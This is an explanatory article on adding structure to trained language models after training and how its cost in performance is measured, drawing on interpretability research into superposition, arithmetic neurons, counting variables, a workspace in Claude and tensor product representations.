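# Adding structure to language models after training, and what it costs in performance

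## What retrofitting means and how its cost is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, and training leaves a transformer with millions or billions of weights that nobody arranged into named parts. Researchers have tried to add such parts afterwards, such as equations, parse trees, dictionaries of features, lists of named concepts, and groups of neurons that run only for some tokens. Every such attempt changes a network that already works, and most make it at least a little worse at predicting text. It is hard to say how much worse, because the usual measures can give very different results for the same model.

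### Inside a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the hidden state, and updates it in a series of blocks. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the hidden state has 768 entries and passes through 12 blocks. The components of each block take the vector as input and add their output to it, so researchers also call the vector the residual stream.

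Attention moves information between positions. Each token's hidden state yields a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, uses the matches to set weights, and gives the token the weighted sum of the corresponding values. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. In a dense layer, every neuron runs for every token.

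Before either component reads the hidden state, a normalisation layer rescales it. The classic version is LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and γ and β are learned vectors. RMSNorm, the common alternative, skips the subtraction of the mean. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that everything except the division by σ can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be folded in because σ differs from token to token. After the last block, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

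### Retrofits and their three aims

A retrofit changes the architecture or internal computation of a model that has already been trained. Fine-tuning changes only the values of the weights. The two are often combined. For example, Heimersheim retrofitted GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation σ in its normalisation layers with fixed constants, and fine-tuned the model while doing so to bring the loss back down. Fine-tuning for this purpose is called recovery training. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on a single GPU.

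The alternative to retrofitting is to train a model from scratch with the desired structure in place. This requires a full pretraining run and produces a different network from the one people wanted to understand or improve.

People retrofit models for different reasons, which the literature does not always distinguish. Some want to *describe* the computation that is already there. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. To check the description, researchers replace the hidden state with the autoencoder's output and run the rest of the model as before. The model itself should not change. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains autoencoders on how this replacement affects the model's final output, but freezes all the model's weights. Adjusting those weights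 too, with small low-rank add-ons called LoRA adapters, can further reduce the performance lost to the replacement, but *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) warns that some researchers may find this undesirable for interpretability. After the adjustment, the autoencoder describes the modified model rather than the original.

Other researchers replace the original computation. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) swaps activations inside a transformer for the sum of the few most similar vectors from a fixed list, then fine-tunes the entire network around that restriction. The result is a new model, which has to be judged on its own performance. Findings about the new model may not apply to the original, and Heimersheim says explicitly that nobody knows whether they do for the GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

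A retrofit can also add computation. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, made the middle layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct run repeatedly, so that the model could take several computational steps before answering. One version trained only 6 million parameters on top of frozen weights. The design preserves the original path when the loop runs once, and in that setting the model was non-inferior to its base on a preregistered question-answering test.

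A 0.2 rise in loss, for example, therefore means something different in each case. For a description, it reflects computation missing from the description. For a replacement, it may just be the starting point of recovery training. For an addition that leaves the old path intact, it suggests something went wrong.

### Loss, perplexity and loss recovered

Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so an increase of δ nats multiplies perplexity by e^δ, whatever the starting loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the increase in loss caused by splicing the "splice cost" and finds standard values between 0.08 and 0.24 nats across nine models.

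A few sequences can distort a model's mean loss. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended LayerNorm removal to GPT-2 XL. On The Pile, a large mixed corpus of text, the altered model's mean loss was 130 nats, against 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was only 1.09, against 1.01. The mean was so high because the altered model was extremely overconfident on a tiny share of sequences.

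Research on sparse autoencoders often reports a rescaled figure, loss recovered:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the three runs needed to compute this score, all over the same text: the intact model, the model with the hidden state at one layer set to zero (the ablation), and the model with that hidden state replaced by the reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a substitute that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

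Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0, deleting the component raises it to 8.0, and splicing in the substitute gives 3.2. Loss recovered is (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.8 / 5.0, or 96%. Despite this high score, perplexity has risen 22%, from about 20.1 to 24.5, which few people would accept in a model they meant to use.

Both figures are correct, but the denominator of the recovery score depends on how much the deletion raises the loss, not on the quality of the substitute. In the same hypothetical example, if a gentler ablation had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same substitute with the same spliced loss would score 90%. The score can also understate a substitute's quality. If deleting a minor component raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1, a substitute that leaves it at 3.05 recovers just 50%, although perplexity is only about 5% above the original's.

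The choice of how to delete a component therefore matters. Researchers usually set its output to zero, but the later layers may never have received a zero vector in training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the batch mean instead, on the grounds that zeros push the network into abnormal states and inflate the apparent effect of the ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a large difference between replacement methods in a related test, which keeps only a small circuit and replaces every other component's output. The model kept 33% of its predictions when the replacements were zeros, but only 3% when they were values from a different input. Zeros made the circuit look better because most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing removes that effect.

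### Putting a price on lost performance

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their autoencoder, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation version of loss recovered. They thought this score was not very informative, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They proposed measuring how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match GPT-4's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction is substituted in. For the same autoencoder, this compute-equivalent was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

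The gap between 98.2% and 10% makes sense because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so the last few hundredths of a nat of improvement take by far the most compute. A substitute whose loss is higher by only that much has therefore given up the improvement that most of the compute produced.

Heimersheim similarly converted the loss increase from LayerNorm removal into model size. At an equal compute budget, a loss difference of 0.05 nats roughly corresponds to having 93 million parameters instead of GPT-2 Small's 117 million. Heimersheim read this estimate off graphs of the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted in 2022 that predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the runs used to fit it well but predicts larger runs badly, and worse as the gap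 in compute widens. A compute-equivalent is more reliable when it falls between models that someone has trained. Even then, it matches the two models only on average loss, and a damaged large model may well have different strengths and weaknesses from an undamaged small one.

### Accuracy, and distance from the original

Benchmark accuracy can be a very insensitive measure of lost performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation out of four, the original GPT-2 Small scored 29.56% and Heimersheim's best version without LayerNorm scored 29.51%. Guessing gives 25%, so the original model had little accuracy to lose.

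In stronger models, a stable accuracy score can hide changes to individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models with compressed copies of themselves, mostly copies that store numbers at lower precision. Across six such schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model tends to choose its wrong answers by smaller margins, so compression changes them more easily. In one 4-bit copy of Llama2-70b, 5.0% of the originally correct answers on the MMLU exam benchmark changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Some of those incorrect answers became correct, nearly offsetting the correct answers that were lost. Perplexity can also hide changes, since gains on some tokens can offset losses on others.

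To see such changes, one has to compare the altered model with the original directly. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and q is the altered model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over positions in the text. A change in loss depends only on the token that actually came next, whereas KL takes in the whole distribution. If the text were a sample from the original model itself, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL exactly. Human text is no such sample, so an altered model can drift away from the original while its loss stays level or even improves.

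KL values from two retrofits are hard to compare unless the base model and the test text are the same. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most probable next token changed (the flip rate). For a small disturbance, the gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion to the size of the disturbance, while KL grows with the square of that size. Averaging KL over tokens therefore gives a few badly affected positions a great deal of weight, and how much depends on the text. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models reported on different models and corpora, with flip rates at least 10% apart, KL ranked the pair in the wrong order in 11% of cases. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, did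 so in 1%. These copies came from compression, layer removal and random noise, so the exact rates may not hold for a bottleneck of named concepts.

### The control that a recovery claim needs

Most retrofits end with further training, which changes a model even if its structure stays the same. A fair comparison therefore gives the original model the same extra training. Baroni and colleagues did this by fine-tuning ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of steps on the same learning-rate schedule. Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned an unaltered copy of their smallest language model, which writes children's stories. The losses below come from these two experiments.

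| Retrofit and test text | Original | Original, fine-tuned | Retrofit, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm removed from GPT-2 Small, tested on OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| LayerNorm removed from GPT-2 Large, tested on The Pile | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 |
| Codes after attention in a one-layer model, tested on TinyStories | 1.82 | 1.57 | 1.66 |

The first and third retrofits have lower loss than the untouched original but higher loss than the control, by 0.07 and 0.09 nats. GPT-2 was both fine-tuned and tested on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so any version of the model would have improved on it. In the story model, part of the drop from 1.82 may only reflect small differences in data handling, such as padding. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting the fine-tuned copy.

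The second row shows the opposite. Fine-tuning on web pages made even the unaltered GPT-2 Large worse on The Pile, by 0.09 nats. Without this control, a reader would attribute the full 0.22 nats to removing LayerNorm.

### Training the altered model to match its former self

Recovery training can use the ordinary next-token loss, as Tamkin and colleagues did, with an extra term to keep the codes close to the activations they replace. The alternative is self-distillation, in which the altered model learns to reproduce the original's probabilities. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a KL divergence averaged over inputs:

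L = average over x of KL( P(y | x; original) ‖ P(y | x; altered) )

KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. That second average is the sum of q over the tokens to which p gives any probability, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. KL is the negative of the first average, so it is at least 0, with equality only if p and q agree on every token. The objective therefore reaches zero only when the altered model gives the same probabilities as the original on essentially every input in the training distribution. With the ordinary loss, a model can lower its loss by learning more about the training text and drift from its former behaviour as it does so.

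The guarantee has limits. If a retrofit is too restrictive to express the original model's behaviour, its KL divergence from the original will stay above zero. The guarantee also does not cover inputs outside the training distribution. Finally, two networks can produce the same probabilities through different internal computations.

Self-distillation also simplifies the control. An unaltered copy of the original model starts with a KL divergence of exactly zero from the original, so the same extra training would leave it unchanged, apart from side effects such as weight decay. The original model can therefore serve as the control. If the recipe also includes the ordinary next-token loss, a separately fine-tuned control is needed again.

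## What structure trained models already contain

Adding structure to a trained model should reduce its performance less if the structure follows divisions that training has already produced. If a model did arithmetic in one set of neurons and grammar in another, engineers could separate the two with little loss in performance. Interpretability researchers have looked for such divisions by reading trained models' hidden states and by changing them during computation. They have found a good deal of structure, but most of it spans many neurons, and very different tasks often share it.

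### Concepts as directions

Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden state, and the hidden state is roughly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "dogs jump". If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for the sentence is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Some versions also weight each vector by how strongly its concept is present.

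Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. A model could avoid this by having one vector for cats as the subject and another for cats as the object, but it would need a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role. McCoy and colleagues consider that unlikely and test a different scheme, tensor product representations, which build the vector for each pairing from one vector for the word and one for its role.

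A hidden state with 768 entries has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose a model has to store three features in them, and spaces their directions 120 degrees apart:

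a = (1, 0)  b = (−0.5, 0.87)  c = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction. If only a is active, the reading is 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. These two false readings are called interference, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero, common in feed-forward layers, removes them. If a and b are both active, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features show up but at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel out, and the hidden state is the same as if none were active. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, so adding the third feature rarely causes errors.

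Neither neuron in this example represents only one feature. The first is positive for a and negative for b and c. Deleting it erases a and lowers the reading for an active b from 1 to 0.75. A retrofit that removes or regroups whole neurons can therefore disturb several features even if its designers meant to change only one.

### Finding circuits by intervention

A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward neurons, that together perform a specific function. Researchers usually identify circuits by changing a component and seeing how the output changes, because a neuron can be active during a task without contributing to it.

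The standard method is activation patching. Take the prompts "47 + 35 =" and "21 + 35 =". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves the activation of one neuron, then runs it on the first prompt and overwrites the same neuron with the saved value. If the probability of 82 falls and the probability of 56 rises, the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, score this indirect effect as

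IE = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch.

Patching every neuron separately takes many runs. Attribution patching takes less computation because it approximates each neuron's effect, multiplying the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. One gradient computation covers all the neurons, but the result is exact only for very small changes. Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer and then patched those one by one.

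Two further tests apply to a whole circuit. A knockout disables the circuit and leaves everything else running, to see whether the model needs the circuit. A keep-only test disables everything else, to see whether the circuit is enough. The results of both tests depend on what replaces the disabled activations, as the earlier comparison of zeros with values from another input showed. Naganna and colleagues used average activations.

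### How models add

Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure for adding. As Naganna and colleagues describe that work, individual feed-forward neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One may fire when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder on division, and another when the two operands are equal. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active it is, which raises the scores of some answers. For 47 + 35, one hypothetical neuron might raise the scores of all numbers from 80 to 89, and another those of all numbers ending in 2. Neither neuron computes the sum, but only 82 gets both boosts.

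Other researchers describe arithmetic in language models in terms of geometric representations of numbers, or two pathways that handle rough size and exact digits separately.

Naganna and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether models use the same neurons to solve a problem written in symbols, as a short story or in Python code. Llama-3-8B, the largest of the three Llama models they tested, got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Separate circuits of different quality could explain this gap, so there was reason to doubt that the neurons were the same.

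When the late-layer neurons were ranked separately for each of the three formats, the lists overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as they grew longer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. Keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer active in the late feed-forward layers nearly restored the intact model's score on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Knocking out the shared neurons sharply lowered the score, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

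In one experiment, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits.

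The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the answer is already largely present by this point in the network. From layer 19 of Llama-3-8B onward, a linear classifier can read the answer off the hidden state at the last token more than half the time. The labels that Naganna and colleagues gave the shared neurons are consistent with this. For addition in symbols, 1,813 labels describe the result and only 491 describe the operands. Copying these neurons from a successful run therefore copies in much of the correct answer, which would repair a mistake wherever it started. The mistake could well start earlier, since Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the attention pathway that brings the operands to the last token in simple sums fails on word problems and code. The evidence for a shared last stage is good, but the earlier stages may differ between formats.

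The neurons' roles change more between formats than the set of neurons does. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same labels in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. A neuron can have several labels, and the overlap between its labels in two formats averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical. The roles are therefore related, but they vary too much to replace a neuron with the rule its label describes and expect the same behaviour in every format.

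### Number variables that fit a program, and some that don't

A computer program would keep a count in a variable, which fixed rules read and update. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such variables in small networks trained on a counting game. Each sequence shows 1 to 20 tokens and then a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. No token stands for a number, so any number system inside the network must come from training.

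Most of the networks were recurrent, carrying a single hidden state forward from token to token. A simple program for the game counts up before the trigger, counts down after it, and stops at zero. Another program keeps two counts, one for each phase, and stops when they match.

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether a network uses either program. This method learns a rotation of the hidden state, z = Qh, that gathers the hypothesized variable into one block of entries in z. The researcher copies that block from one sequence into another, rotates back and continues running the network. For example, if the first sequence has shown 3 tokens, the second has shown 7, and the block holds the count, copying the block from the second into the first just before the trigger should make the network produce 7 responses in the first sequence. The alignment score is the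 share of trials in which every token matches the program's prediction.

The results depended heavily on whether the game used the same token before and after the trigger. When the tokens differed, recurrent networks fitted the up-and-down program well. When they were the same, gated recurrent units, one type of recurrent network, still solved more than 99% of trials, but their alignment was low. A third program, written to match what the researchers saw in the hidden states of these networks, reached only 58.1% alignment.

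Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map in place of a rotation. Alignment for these networks rose above 95% for both the up-and-down program and the program with two counts. Both can fit because the single count is the difference between the two counts, which a linear map can compute. A flexible map can therefore let researchers control the network without revealing which program it runs.

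Even the best-fitting variables were not quite like integers. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so Grant and colleagues call the variables "graded". The variables were also not confined to single neurons. In one network with a 20-entry hidden state, two neurons tracked the count closely, but copying both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials.

Shallow transformers solved the same game by recomputing the answer from the earlier tokens at each step, rather than keeping a running count. In effect, they added 1 for each token before the trigger and subtracted 1 for each response. Some could also rely partly on position. Attention gives a transformer access to all the earlier tokens, so it has less need to store a total. These transformers therefore had no stored count that a symbolic counter could replace. They had only one or two layers, though,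 and a large language model may do something else.

### Syntax probes, and information that goes unused

The two neurons that tracked the count without controlling it are a small case of a general problem, and the study of syntax has a well-known version of it. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether a sentence's parse tree is present in a model's hidden states. The probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance

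d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

matches the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns attach to the verb, so each is one step from "chase" and two steps from the other. The probe would fit this sentence perfectly if B sent "chase" to (0, 0), "cats" to (1, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1), because the squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2.

If one matrix works across many new sentences, the hidden states contain enough information to recover tree distances by a linear map, but the model itself may never recover them. Word order and parts of speech help predict text, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled trees can learn to combine such clues into a tree. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper on Claude's internal representations, makes the general point that a probe may recover information the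 model encodes but does not use. To show that the model uses the tree, a researcher has to change the encoded tree and check that the model's behaviour changes to match.

### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the hidden state at one position shifts the final layer's hidden state at that position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

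J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens combines this matrix with the model's output matrix to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. In the middle and later layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the hidden state.

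The model uses this small part for much of its reasoning. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this redirected the answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

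The researchers also tested whether the rest of a concept's representation, which is much larger than its lens directions, would have worked equally well. They built vectors for the hidden middle step by another method and split each into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

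Different computations use the same directions. Swapping the France direction for the China direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, so either the sharing is far from complete or the lens finds some concepts only imperfectly. Each lens direction stands for a single token, and many concepts have no single-token name.

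Much routine processing doesn't depend on these directions. When the model processes a Spanish passage, "Spanish" shows up in the lens whatever the task is. Swapping it for "French" makes the model identify the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the model still writes fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So even in a large production model, a label can be decoded during a task that doesn't use it. The model must also represent the passage's language in some other form, which it uses for writing.

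The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processors in the brain exchange information through a common space. Gurnee and colleagues found something like the common space, but they say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of clearly separate modules. Two of the theory's developers contrast Claude with the brain in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons, whereas the workspace directions in Claude run through the same units that carry everything else.

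In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less convinced by some of the finer claims about the workspace's structure, and suspects that some may not hold for other models. He also gives a reason to expect shared directions. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, a common format means that none of them has to translate. A concept that passes only from one particular circuit to another may not need the common format.

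### What this predicts for retrofits

None of these studies changed a model's architecture, so they can only suggest how much damage a retrofit will do at first. Recovery training might then repair the damage, or move the computation somewhere else.

Dividing a trained model's hidden state by directions should fit the model better than dividing it by neurons. Superposition implies this, and the counting networks support it on a small scale. This is a reason to prefer methods that rewrite the hidden state in new coordinates, such as sparse autoencoders, over methods that assign a meaning to each existing neuron. A good fit still wouldn't prove that the model uses the new coordinates, since two different counting programs fitted the same network.

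A calculator looks easiest to attach at the end of a model's arithmetic computation. Llama uses the same late neurons for arithmetic problems written as symbols, stories or code, so a calculator that wrote its result into the hidden state there could work for all three formats. Extracting the operands is likely to be harder, because the earlier routing seems to differ between formats. Llama also has no single adder to replace, because its arithmetic is spread across hundreds of neurons per layer with overlapping roles.

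Dividing feed-forward layers into experts by subject or format looks riskier. If prose, code and equations each went to their own expert, each expert would need a copy of the shared arithmetic neurons. Keeping a small common group running for every token and dividing only the rest should hurt performance less, since the overlap between formats shrinks beyond the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Grouping neurons that tend to fire together might find such a common group without anyone having to specify it.

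The natural place for a bottleneck of named concepts is the band of layers where Claude's workspace operates, from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. If only the named concepts could pass through, the bottleneck would block most of the hidden state, including whatever keeps a Spanish passage in Spanish. A second, unnamed channel would preserve that processing, but it would also let through information that the names don't describe.

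The usual scores may also fail to show the damage. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, sparing tokens the model was about to output. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. Most predictions on ordinary text suffered much less than the two-step answers. Translation and summarisation fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the model coped better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

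Attention has a similar weak point. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy lens directions between positions most strongly and faithfully. Disabling them changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In a separate test, they planted a concept in the hidden states of the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with those heads intact and 9% without them. A retrofit that replaced these heads badly could pass a perplexity test and still lose much of the model's ability to reason in its hidden states. Its evaluation should therefore include multi-step questions that the model has to answer without writing out the steps.

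## Symbolic equations in place of a model's internal vectors

One way to test whether a model's hidden states have symbolic structure is to write an equation for them, replace the model's vectors with the equation's output, and check whether the model still answers correctly. McCoy and colleagues, who posted their paper on 30 August 2026, did this with small networks that rearrange letters and then with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weights language model from OpenAI. They kept the models' weights fixed, so the equation describes the models' existing hidden states.

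### The binding problem

A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and a plain sum of symbol vectors is the same for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To tell them apart, a network has to bind each item to its place in the structure, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If every pairing of a noun with a grammatical position had its own vector, 10,000 nouns and 20 positions would require 200,000 vectors, and what the network had learned about "cats" as a subject would not help it with "cats" as an object.

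Tensor product representations need only 10,020 vectors, one for each noun and one for each position. Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, proposed them in the late 1980s. He called the items fillers and their places roles. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each entry of a filler's vector f by each entry of its role's vector r, which gives a matrix for the pair. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

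Here is a small example with two nouns and no verb. Suppose the vectors are

cats = (1, 2)  dogs = (3, 1)  subject = (1, 0)  object = (1, 1)

Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, the sentence in which cats do the chasing is

cats ⊗ subject = [1, 0], [2, 0]

dogs ⊗ object = [3, 3], [1, 1]

sum = [4, 3], [3, 1]

If the dogs do the chasing, the sum is [4, 1], [3, 2], so the two sentences now have different representations. The words can also be recovered from the sum. Finding the subject requires a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, here (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the first sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which form the vector for "cats". Recovery is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and often works well even when one is.

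A hidden state is a list of numbers, not a matrix, and nothing guarantees that its entries line up with the matrix's entries. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the matrix into a list and add a linear map:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The first sentence flattens to (4, 3, 3, 1). If one row of W is (1, 0, −1, 2) and the matching entry of b is 0.5, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 4 − 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. Both words and both roles affect this number, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would probably miss the structure.

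The equation is still quite restrictive. If roles count letters from the left, for instance, the hidden states for four strings of letters have to satisfy

h(QMZ) − h(QS) + h(VS) = h(VMZ)

because subtracting QS and adding VS swaps the Q in first place for a V and changes nothing else. An ordinary neural network is under no obligation to obey this.

### Fitting the equation to a network

McCoy, Linzen, Smolensky and a fourth researcher introduced DISCOVER, the method for finding the equation, in 2019 for recurrent networks. To use it, a researcher first chooses a role scheme, a rule for assigning a role to each item in the input. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the mean squared error between the equation's output and the network's hidden states. To test the equation, the researcher computes its output for new inputs, substitutes that for the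 network's own encoding and runs the rest of the network. The approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's entire output is correct.

The fit never uses the network's output, so the final test is separate from the training. Distributed alignment search, which Grant and colleagues used on their counting networks, instead trains directly on whether an intervention succeeds.

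The first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. Each network had an encoder that turned the list into vectors and a decoder that produced the output from them. The networks used four architectures, including a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder could read only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to hold the whole list.

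For recurrent networks that reversed lists, a bidirectional scheme, which counts each letter's place from both ends, gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten reruns. Counting only from the right did nearly as well and counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. The bidirectional scheme averaged above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists.

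A scheme that gave every letter the same role failed on all three tasks. It did much better on networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the input order doesn't matter. This is reassuring because it suggests that the fit depends on what the network encodes. But no scheme averaged above 87.1% on sorting for the ordinary transformer, so DISCOVER can fall short on a simple task.

### Sentences stored in a period

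A language model has a vector for every token, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose one to represent a whole sentence. They used the vector at the final period, the first position at which the model has read all the words. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, at five depths each.

A separate six-layer transformer was trained to reconstruct the text from the period's vector alone, to check that the vector held the sentence. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It was typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time for more complex sentences, with a single wrong word counting as failure.

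They then gave the same decoder the output of the equation. With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder again reconstructed every simple sentence. On lists, the bidirectional scheme did about as well as the model's own vectors. On complex sentences, the equation's output often did much better than the model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the equation's.

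The decoder made fewer mistakes with the equation's approximate vectors than with the real ones, even though it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues explain that the real vectors follow the pattern of words and positions imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on the pattern and makes mistakes where a vector departs from it. The equation produces the pattern without the departures, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes. The researchers add that the pattern must be present in the real vectors in some sense, or the decoder would not have learned to rely on it.

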